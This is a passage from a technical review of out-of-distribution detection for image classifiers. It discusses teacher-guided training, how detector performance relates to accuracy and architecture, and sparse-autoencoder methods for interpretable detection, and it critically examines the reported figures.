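The filter worked badly on Rock. Rock's training images include close-ups, whole rock formations and what appears to be a marble countertop, and these outliers raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for Colon. With the filter in place, nearest neighbours still had an FPR95 of 52.5% on other domains. Frozen DINOv2 features with no fixed threshold had an FPR95 of only 6.6% on the same data, so the problem was the threshold, not the encoder. Lowering the threshold to cover 98% of the training images reduced FPR95 to 27.9%, but a lower threshold also rejects more genuine inputs. The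 filter also requires running a second network on every input.

### Teacher-guided training

The second repair changes the classifier's features during training. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a frozen DINOv2 network acts as a teacher and the classifier is the student:

1. For each training image $x$, compute the teacher's features $u(x)$. Also compute their mean $\mu_c$ for each class and their overall mean $\mu$.
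2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. With $P_{\text{cls}}$ as the projection onto those directions, what remains is $u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x) - \mu)$.
3. Attach a small extra network $h$ to the student, and train it to predict this remainder from the student's features $z$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big]$$

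4. After training, discard both the teacher and $h$, and run any post-hoc detector on the student's features.

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. The second term falls only if the student's features vary with things the class labels ignore, such as lighting, texture and style. The student is trained on only one domain, so the loss doesn't determine how it responds to a picture of a street or a handwritten digit. The method works only if features that track variation within the domain also respond to pictures from outside it.

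On average they did. For the ResNet-50, the paper reports these FPR95 values on other domains:

| Score | Ordinary training | Teacher-guided training | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 11.61 points |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 10.78 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 12.87 points |

The paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. The two nearest-neighbour values differ by 12.27 points, not 12.87. The appendix results for individual datasets also imply a smaller gain for the Mahalanobis score, about 7 points (from an average of 22.5% to 15.6%). These discrepancies don't change the direction of the effect.

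This is better causal evidence than the filter provides, because only the training objective changed, while the architecture, images, labels and detectors stayed the same. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits. Colon and EuroSAT are the most convincing cases. The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 fell from 12.7% to 0.7% on Colon and from 13.7% to 1.8% on EuroSAT, while classification accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on each, so the student had not simply become a better classifier.

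Results on other datasets are harder to interpret. Accuracy also rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food, so better features in general may explain part of the improvement in detection. The teacher raises the rank but also adds information from a huge image collection. An experiment that raised the rank without a teacher could separate the two effects.

Yang and colleagues write that the reduction in FPR95 grows in proportion to the gain in effective rank. They illustrate this with five datasets, leaving out Yoga and Garbage, which fit the pattern less well. On Yoga, the effective rank rose tenfold, from 4.5 to 47.0, but detection with the Mahalanobis score got slightly worse (30.2% to 31.7%) and accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Extra directions in feature space help detection only if unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in those directions. On Garbage, the average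 rank fell and detection with the Mahalanobis score also got worse.

Logit-based scores also improved on average, but not reliably. On Fashion, the energy score's FPR95 rose from 15.8% to 53.7%. The best weight $\lambda$ also depended on the detector. With satellite images as ID, increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowered FPR95 on other domains from 28.7% to 14.6% for ReAct but raised it from 10.2% to 24.5% for SCALE, another logit-based detector. A developer would need examples of OOD inputs to choose $\lambda$ well.

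### What the repairs leave unsolved

Neither repair helps much with unseen classes within the domain, which the filter lets through by design. With teacher-guided training, the ResNet's average FPR95 on unseen classes fell from 70.1% to 59.1% for the Mahalanobis score and from 70.3% to 68.4% for nearest neighbours. The appendix figures again imply a smaller improvement for Mahalanobis, from 68.4% to 63.2%, and on kidney tissue its FPR95 rose slightly, to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues call this part of the problem "largely unsolved". It matters most for a medical classifier, which is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar disease than an image from an unrelated domain.

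Both repairs depend on a teacher whose features distinguish the relevant domains. A student with the same pretraining as its teacher gained little. With DINOv2 as both, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The frozen teacher's FPR95 was 1.1%, so fine-tuning had removed or obscured much of what the student started with, despite the extra loss term.

No other group appears to have published a replication of either repair. The closest independent evidence is about the failure itself and comes from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* examined a classifier of surgical images that based its decisions mainly on the regions showing instruments. In a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features, unfamiliar images from another surgical dataset clustered near the class "Grasper", a type of surgical instrument. Feature-based detectors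 also did substantially better than logit-based and hybrid ones, which agrees with the results for Colon and Tissue. As with the dogs and cats in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, overlap in such a map doesn't show that the network had lost the information needed to detect those images.

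## Comparisons across architectures and pretrained models

The experiments on narrow data show how training can damage features. The best support for the assumption comes from studies that compare many networks trained on broad data. If meaningful features make detectors reliable, a network that classifies familiar classes well should also tend to detect unfamiliar ones.

### Accuracy as a guide to detection

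Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting OOD inputs. They had reason to expect the reverse, because a strong classifier might fit its training classes so closely that it ignores everything else. They trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in each of several standard datasets and used the remaining classes as OOD. Across datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Some of that correlation comes from pooling datasets, since classification and detection are both easy on handwritten digits and both hard on small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

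They then compared ImageNet classifiers from five architecture families. The OOD images came from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's thousand classes were drawn. The correlation was 0.63 for 1,000 OOD classes far from the training classes in ImageNet's category tree, and 0.88 for 1,000 closer ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

Their training experiment is better evidence than these correlations. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, longer training, stronger random alterations of the training images and slightly softened labels raised the AUROC for MSP from the published 0.577 to 0.827. Similar changes raised ARPL+CS, an elaborate method designed for unseen classes, only from 0.782 to 0.825. Much of its original lead must have come from a better-trained classifier.

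The theoretical explanation is weaker. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are better calibrated, and therefore less confident about new classes. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. But calibration is an average over inputs from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still have any level of confidence on inputs from a new class.

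Near-OOD inputs also remained hard to detect with highly accurate classifiers. A bird classifier with 86.2% accuracy had an AUROC of 0.883 on the easier unseen species, but 0.793 on species that shared more attributes, such as bill shape, with a known species.

### Large pretrained transformers

In 2021, the best AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 was about 0.85. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 0.96 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by fine-tuning a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K on the CIFAR-100 data. They also tried the task themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96.

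They compared several architectures, all pretrained on the same collection:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |

The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the ViT but worse at detecting CIFAR-10, so accuracy can't explain the difference in detection. The attention mechanism that defines transformers can't explain it either, because the MLP-Mixer has no attention and detected CIFAR-10 almost as well as the ViT.

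Fort and colleagues also compared ViTs pretrained with and without labels. The ViT pretrained without labels reached 89.0% accuracy and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.888. When they stopped fine-tuning the label-pretrained ViT early, at 88.7% accuracy, it still had an AUROC of 0.931. Labels in pretraining therefore seem to help even at nearly equal accuracy, although the ViT pretrained without labels came from another group and may have differed in other ways.

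The ViT's features contained information that the unsupervised scores did not use. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on these features with one image from each of the ten OOD classes, the AUROC rose to 0.987. Pretraining also helped with genetic sequences, where a transformer pretrained without labels raised the best AUROC on a benchmark from 0.66 to 0.77.

The choice of pretraining data is a problem for the claim about unseen classes, though. ImageNet-21K covers everyday animals and vehicles, as does CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their own comparison, where the ViT stood out from the trend but had been pretrained on the "unseen" categories. Exposure doesn't explain why the ViT beat the ResNets, which had the same pretraining data, but it does mean that the 0.96 measures detection of classes absent from fine-tuning rather than classes the network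 had never encountered.

### A survey of 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested the link on a much larger scale. They objected to ImageNet-O because its makers had selected images that fooled a ResNet-50. Every other network they tested outperformed the ResNet-50 on it.

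Their alternative builds a separate test for each network:

1. Take the ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with the thousand training classes.
2. For each class, average the network's confidence over 150 images. High confidence means that the class is hard for this network to detect.
3. Sort the classes by difficulty and pick out eleven groups of 1,000, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
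4. Measure the AUROC at each level with 50 other images per class.

This avoids favouring one network, but the classes at a given level may differ considerably between networks. Most classes appeared at every level for at least one network, but a few were hard for nearly all the networks. For instance, every network classified more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look very similar.

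With MSP as the score, networks with higher accuracy tended to have higher average AUROC (Spearman rank correlation 0.65). Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. For those networks, AUROC correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well MSP separated correct predictions from wrong ones on familiar images.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, helped most at the harder levels, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped most at the easier ones. But the test classes also came from ImageNet-21K, so even in matched pairs, the gain from pretraining could be due to earlier exposure to those classes.

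Some of the ViTs detected out-of-distribution inputs best. Others did much worse, even when trained on a similar amount of data, and the researchers could not identify what caused the difference.

### Accuracy with a fixed architecture

By 2026 the claim about accuracy had become much narrower. *One Model, Many Behaviors* criticises both earlier studies for varying architecture along with training. Its 56 networks are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and differ only in how they were trained. AUROC averaged over 21 detectors rose with accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.38) up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that, the correlation was −0.08.

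The average correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, but the detection methods differed widely. AUROC fell markedly in the more accurate networks for ReAct and SCALE, but hardly at all for some other methods. Even where AUROC rises with accuracy, the logits may matter more than accuracy, because most of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarial examples, which both lowers accuracy and squeezes the logits together.

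The criticism doesn't fully apply to Vaze and colleagues, because their training experiment also kept the architecture fixed. Their small network started from a weak training recipe, so its improvement is consistent with the rising part of the newer curve.

Part of the link between accuracy and detection is simple arithmetic. A familiar image that the network misclassifies often has low confidence, so MSP tends to rank it among the OOD images. If a share $a$ of the familiar images are classified correctly, then

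$$A = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A$ is the overall AUROC, and $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs when only correctly or only wrongly classified images serve as ID. The first two columns below are averages from *One Model, Many Behaviors*. The last column is what the formula gives if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and nothing else changes.

| Score | $A_{\text{correct}}$ | $A_{\text{wrong}}$ | Gain in $A$ |
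|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| GRAM (feature statistics from many layers) | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.000 |

With MSP, a more accurate network can gain more than two points of AUROC without responding differently to OOD inputs. Most of the evidence that more accurate networks are better at OOD detection comes from experiments that used MSP or a similar score.

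The link between accuracy and detection also depends on the score used. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares pretrained vision networks and finds that an accuracy advantage of more than ten points often brings no improvement in detection. Relative Mahalanobis helped most on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. It substantially improved detection on two such transformers, in some cases matching or exceeding their fine-tuned, more accurate counterparts.

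### What a correlation across networks can show

Public networks differ in architecture, size, training data and recipe all at once, and the newer ones tend to have more of everything. A correlation across such a collection can be strong even if accuracy does no good. Take six invented networks:

| Family | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Older, trained on ImageNet alone | 74%, 76%, 78% | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 |
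| Newer, pretrained on more data | 82%, 84%, 86% | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 |

Within each family, the more accurate network is always the worse detector. Across all six networks, though, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.85, because the newer family is better at both.

A high correlation within one architecture family is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because larger ResNets also have more features and more capacity. Comparisons that use matched pairs or a fixed architecture come closer to a causal test, but they usually change the whole training recipe. This may alter the size of the features, the spread within classes and the confidence of the predictions, any of which could affect a detector.

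The cause of the correlation may not matter for choosing a network. A developer choosing from several hundred public classifiers to use with MSP can reasonably start with the accurate ones. The correlation is much less useful for choosing among the most accurate ones, or for deciding whether to work on another point of accuracy. It also can't show that the features are meaningful, because networks can reach high accuracy by relying on shortcuts.

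### The best score changes with the network

If the quality of the features were all that mattered, a better network would improve every detector, and the detectors would keep roughly the same order. They don't. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran seven standard scores on two public ImageNet classifiers, as baselines for a new method that uses sparse autoencoders. These are the average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets:

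| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.890 | 0.856 |
| SHE (feature-based) | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Maximum logit | 0.753 | 0.872 |
| Energy | 0.708 | 0.871 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the seven on the transformer and the worst on the ResNet. Energy was the worst on the transformer but within half a point of second place on the ResNet. The contrast was greatest on handwritten digits, where energy had an AUROC of 0.527 on the transformer and 0.968 on the ResNet. A developer who tested only the ResNet would have chosen energy over Mahalanobis, and then lost 19 points on moving to the transformer.

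The comparison can't establish that transformers suit distance-based scores and convolutional networks suit logit-based ones, because it has only one network of each kind, and the two may differ in training as well as architecture. Other results count against such a simple rule and show that architecture alone doesn't determine how well a score works. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, the best combination of network and score was a large ViT with the maximum logit. The maximum logit improved on MSP by 10.6% for that network but did worse than MSP on most other networks. The survey didn't test distance-based scores on all the networks, so one of them might have done better. The nearest-neighbour score, which reached 0.874 here, did worse than chance on a ViT-B/16 in the *CORE* experiments, though those used far fewer reference images and different OOD data.

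Changing only how a network is trained can also change how the detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* attributes 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of OOD data. The pairing of network and detector accounts for about a fifth overall, and a third when near OOD data, on which most detectors struggle, is excluded. ReAct and SCALE did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers usually use to develop detectors. Newer recipes that blend training images make the features sparser and change the large activations that these detectors rely on. GRAM and fDBD, which measures distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, lost only about two points on average relative to the original recipe.

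### Choosing a detector from the geometry of the features

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) asked whether measurements of a network could predict the right detector for it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet to train a VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and to fine-tune a pretrained ViT. They compared 20 detection scores and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images.

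Small differences in average AUROC can be due to chance, so the researchers compared the scores' ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, then identify which scores can't be statistically distinguished from the top-ranked one, and these count as joint winners. The researchers also compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, which removes the arithmetic link between AUROC and classification accuracy.

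On the VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were usually among the best scores for near OOD data, and scores based on angles or distances replaced them as the data became more distant. On the ViT, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features. Keeping only the main feature directions before computing the Mahalanobis score improved it in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, which supports the earlier point about irrelevant directions.

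The researchers then described each network with eight measures of neural collapse. In a Mantel test, networks with similar geometry also tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to predict the winning scores from the geometry, then applied it to ResNet-18s. They measured regret, which is how much worse the best score on the predicted shortlist performs than the best of all 20. They measured performance with AUGRC, which reflects the errors that remain as a system accepts more or fewer inputs, and lower is better.

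| OOD data | Regret of the predicted shortlist | Regret of the best fixed score |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1.02 | 2.07 |
| Middle | 1.18 | 3.52 |
| Far | 0.39 | 2.40 |

The comparison favors the shortlist, which contains about four to six scores on average. Its regret is calculated from whichever of these performs best on the test data, whereas the baseline is a single fixed score. A fixed list of the same length would be a fairer baseline. The predictor also takes as input whether the OOD data will be near, middle or far, which a developer seldom knows beforehand.

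The researchers conclude that the geometry of the features matters more than the design of the score. Their results do show that the score has to match the geometry. They acknowledge that the link is a correlation and that they tested the transfer only from one convolutional network to another. Collapse, training data and number of classes changed together in these experiments, so deliberately changing a network's geometry might not change which detector works best in the predicted way.

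### New classes in a familiar style

To separate the effect of new classes from that of a new style, Yang and colleagues also ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks with their *ImageNet-OOD* images. The table compares these with OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source:

| Score | AUROC, OpenImage-O | AUROC, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
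| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B (prunes activations) | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| Maximum cosine similarity | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 |

On OpenImage-O, the best detector beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest lead over MSP was 0.9 points, and the two pure distance scores were far behind. Much of the progress since MSP therefore seems to be in detecting differences between collections of photographs.

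In one example, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still rated it as more familiar than 95% of the OOD images, but ViM and ReAct rated it as more familiar than only about 61%.

The detectors were also tested on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so it gives a detector no basis for calling any image familiar, and every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 0.5, but the detectors flagged blurred photographs as OOD and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Detectors can evidently react to blur and noise even when the network has learned no features.

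Even the small gains on new classes were of doubtful value. The maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points, but it ranked the new classes no lower than MSP did. It gained by giving higher scores to images of familiar classes that the classifier had got wrong. When the goal was to catch every wrong prediction, MSP led by 2.8 points.

These results cover only convolutional networks, and Yang and colleagues left out all living things because those categories overlap in confusing ways. The Mahalanobis score might well have done better on a transformer, as it did for Karmacharya and colleagues. But the OOD datasets Karmacharya and colleagues used mix new classes with new styles, so their comparison doesn't settle whether it would have.

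### Digits, textures and sensor noise

One might at least expect inputs that look nothing like the training data to be easy. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, describe a "Simplicity Paradox", in which detectors that do well on complex images miss simple or noisy ones. Their main example is a CIFAR-100 classifier that receives handwritten digits. The numbers are FPR95, the share of digits accepted:

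| Score | WideResNet-28-10 | DenseNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.8% | 82.9% | 35.2% |
| Energy | 0.01% | 62.9% | 19.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.3% | 1.6% | 83.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| D-KNN (their repair) | 2.3% | 5.5% | 54.9% |

The failure occurs with some combinations of detection score, architecture and test data but not others. On the WideResNet, the energy score caught almost every digit that the Mahalanobis score missed. Nearest neighbours missed 31.3% of the digits on the WideResNet, almost none on the DenseNet and most on the ResNet-18. For textures on the WideResNet, nearest neighbours did better than energy, wrongly accepting 41.0% of them compared with 85.3%.

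Peng and colleagues blame neural collapse. In the WideResNet, the main directions of feature space contained 490 times as much variance as all the remaining directions, so changes in the remaining directions barely affect ordinary distances. D-KNN splits each feature vector into these two parts, measures the nearest-neighbour distance in each, rescales both distances to a common spread and averages them.

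The improvement from 31.3% to 2.3% suggests that the minor directions contained a useful signal. But this doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis score and ViM, which already give weight to those directions, accepted 100% and 97.0% of the digits. Perhaps plain images activate so few features that their residuals are unusually small, which would lead both scores to classify them as in-distribution. The experiments don't test this explanation.

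To simulate sensor noise, the researchers added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-100 photographs. They report that AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.949, but 0.797 is the score for MSP. Ordinary nearest neighbours already scored 0.934, so the repair itself added 1.5 points. Whether a detector should flag a noisy photograph of a known object depends on the task.

Giving the minor directions more weight made detection worse in some other cases. On the DenseNet, D-KNN accepted more digits than plain nearest neighbours did. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered the average FPR95 over seven OOD datasets from 57.1% to 54.6%, but raised it from 11.9% to 15.9% on textures and from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O.

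## Inspecting the features a detector relies on

A detector can have a high AUROC whether it responds to what an image shows or to something incidental, such as its style. A developer could check which by inspecting the features before trusting the detector. Single activations are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. This can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

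A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a longer code $z$ with few active units, then reconstructs the original from the code:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, (0.2, 3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 3, 0, 2). Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$. Each active unit adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the reconstruction, so the autoencoder reconstructs every input from a few reusable directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept a person could name.

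### How SAID scores an image

SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection), which Karmacharya and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses these codes to detect OOD images. It works as follows:

1. Freeze a trained classifier and choose a set of layers $L$. Train one top-k SAE on each layer's activations for the ID training images.
2. Compute the mean code $\mu_{c,l}$ of every class $c$ at every chosen layer $l$. With a thousand classes and four layers, this gives 4,000 vectors.
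3. For a test image, find the class $\hat c$ that the classifier predicts and compute the image's code $z_l$ at each layer.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between each code and the mean code of the predicted class, and average over the layers:

$$S_{\text{SAID}}(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

Suppose there are two layers with four units each, and the mean codes for "dog" are (3, 4, 0, 0) in the early layer and (4, 0, 3, 0) in the late one. The classifier labels all three of these images "dog":

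| Image | Early code | Late code | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dog | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A noisy photograph of a dog | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (4, 0, 3, 0) | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.74 |
| An unfamiliar animal | (3, 4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 3) | 1.00, 0.64 | 0.82 |

A threshold of 0.9 accepts the ordinary dog and flags the other two. But averaging can hide a difference. If SAID averaged over four layers and the unfamiliar animal differed only in the last, the animal's score would be $(1+1+1+0.64)/4 = 0.91$, and the detector would accept it.

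The codes are less sparse than the name suggests. For the ViT-B/16, the researchers used 2,048 units, with 128 active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. The transformer's class token, the vector that summarises the image, has only 768 numbers. Detection improved as they raised $k$, the number of active units, and levelled off only beyond 448, so the best code for detection may have more active units than a person would want to inspect.

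### What SAID detects and what it misses

With ImageNet as ID, SAID had these results on new classes:

| OOD images | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | FPR95, ViT-B/16 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | FPR95, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 83.8% | 0.643 | 84.4% |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 47.8% | 0.784 | 63.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.929 | 26.9% | 0.875 | 45.2% |
| iNaturalist | 0.964 | 15.2% | 0.920 | 29.1% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 20.2% | 0.976 | 11.5% |
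| Medical scans (COVID) | 0.981 | 7.7% | 0.976 | 8.7% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.982 | 6.2% | 0.996 | 1.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 3.5% | 0.998 | 0.4% |
| Average | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |

By comparison, the best baseline averaged 0.894 on the transformer and 0.893 on the ResNet, where ViM still had a slightly lower FPR95 than SAID. On the transformer, about 87% of SAID's lead over the best baseline comes from textures, digits, clothing and medical scans, which look least like ImageNet photographs.

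SSB-Hard contains the unfamiliar ImageNet-21K classes that Vaze and colleagues chose because they are close to the familiar ones. At the usual threshold, SAID on the transformer accepted 83.8% of these images. On the ResNet, both logit-based baselines detected them better than SAID did.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a top-k sparse autoencoder on the class token of a ViT-B/16 and called the units most active for each class its core features. Different classes had almost no core features in common. When the classifier mistook a plant or animal photograph from iNaturalist for a plant pot, the photograph activated the core features of "plant pot" but hardly activated those of an unrelated class, "rosehip". The activations were weaker and more evenly spread than those for real plant pots. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that detectors respond to the absence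 of familiar features. It may also explain why close relatives of a familiar class are hard to detect, since they probably have most of its features.

Oh and colleagues score an image by how much the pattern of its core activations differs from the class average. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after scaling both patterns to sum to one. The method's FPR95 averaged 41.0% over five OOD datasets, the best of 13 methods, but was 82.4% on SSB-Hard. On a Swin transformer, it averaged 44.0%, behind two versions of the Mahalanobis score. The researchers attribute this to Swin's less sharply defined class patterns.

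### Why corruptions show in earlier layers

Karmacharya and colleagues also tested SAID on familiar classes under covariate shift. In two-dimensional maps of the transformer's SAE codes, corrupted ImageNet photographs formed separate clusters for each type of corruption at layers 4 and 7, but largely overlapped with clean photographs in the final layer.

Training probably causes this, because a noisy image of a dog and a clean one have the same correct label, so a good classifier's later layers should respond to the dog and not to the noise. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, which noise changes directly. SAID's AUROC on the corrupted images was also higher at earlier layers, which is better evidence than a two-dimensional map.

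The best layer for detection doesn't depend simply on the kind of shift. The new classes in Textures were also easiest to detect in early layers, but those in NINCO were easiest to detect in the final layer, as were the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R.

SAID's AUROC rose on every dataset when it used several layers instead of only the last. The extra layers improved the nearest-neighbour score even more, with either SAE codes or raw activations, so the benefit doesn't depend on sparse codes. SAID still had the higher AUROC overall, and it stores only the class means instead of a large reference set. The extra layers sometimes made detection worse for a Mahalanobis variant.

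### Do the active concepts match the picture?

To make the codes readable, Karmacharya and colleagues collected the training images that activated each unit most strongly and asked GPT-5.5 to label the unit by describing what those images had in common. They then tested the labels on new images: 200 ID images from 40 classes, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. For each image, GPT-5.5 judged whether the labels of the three most active units at each layer could apply.

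The share of matching labels (concept agreement) was higher for ID images than for either kind of OOD image. This gap was larger in later layers, whereas corruptions are easiest to detect in early ones. The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. An early unit might have a label such as "grid or mesh-like patterns", which fits many kinds of picture, and an unusual combination of such units can lower the SAID score even if every label fits.

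The researchers caution that a mismatch in a late layer may be a consequence of changes in earlier ones. There are also reasons to doubt that the test shows whether a detector relies on meaningful features:

- **The labels come from another model.** GPT-5.5 both wrote the labels and judged them, so its mistakes could affect both steps. The instructions also told it to reject a label only if it clearly did not fit, which favours agreement.
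- **Agreement is correlational.** A matching label doesn't show that the unit affected the detector's decision. To test that, someone would have to switch the unit off and recompute the score.
- **Some disagreement is built in.** Every label describes ImageNet training images. A medical scan must activate some of these units, and few of their labels will suit it, even if the network represents the scan in a distinctive way.

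An SAE also cannot restore what the encoder discarded, since it computes its code from the activations alone. It may lose more information because it trains only on ID images. If the training activations never vary along some direction, the SAE can reconstruct them perfectly without encoding variation along it. An OOD image whose activations differ from those of an ID image only along that direction would then get the same code as the ID image.

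### Readable labels from untrained networks

If readable labels showed that a network had learned meaningful features, an untrained network should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. A larger language model described each sampled unit, then used the description to predict which words activated it.

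For many of the models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. When the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared, the accuracy of the predictions fell to near chance. The descriptions for the other random models therefore probably reflect structure in the text, which even an untrained network passes on.

The score did not reflect one difference between the units of random and trained models. At every depth of the random models, many units responded to one or a few specific words, while the later units of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, also found only slightly better descriptions for a trained model than for a random one, but a much larger difference when it used labelled data to test what the units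 contain. Repeating the concept-agreement test on a vision transformer with random weights would show how much of the gap depends on learning.

Human judges can replace the labelling model. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical expert groups of medical images that activated the same SAE unit, without revealing how they chose them. The expert named features the images shared, such as the opening of the appendix. Each group also included an OOD image that the classifier confidently assigned to the same class although the unit was barely active. The expert picked out these images and noted that they lacked the shared feature. This shows that confident predictions can occur without the usual evidence for a class. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected the OOD images for their low activation.

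Their detector, CAPS, adds the directions of the 20 most typical SAE units for the predicted class to the final-layer activation $h$ and measures how much the class's logit rises. The network rescales $h$ before computing the logits, so adding more of a direction that is already strong has little effect. Suppose, for example, that the network scales $h$ to length one and uses the first coordinate as the logit. Adding (1, 0) to (10, 1) raises the logit by only about 0.001, but adding it to (1, 10) raises it by about 0.10. A large rise therefore suggests that the image lacked the features of its predicted class.

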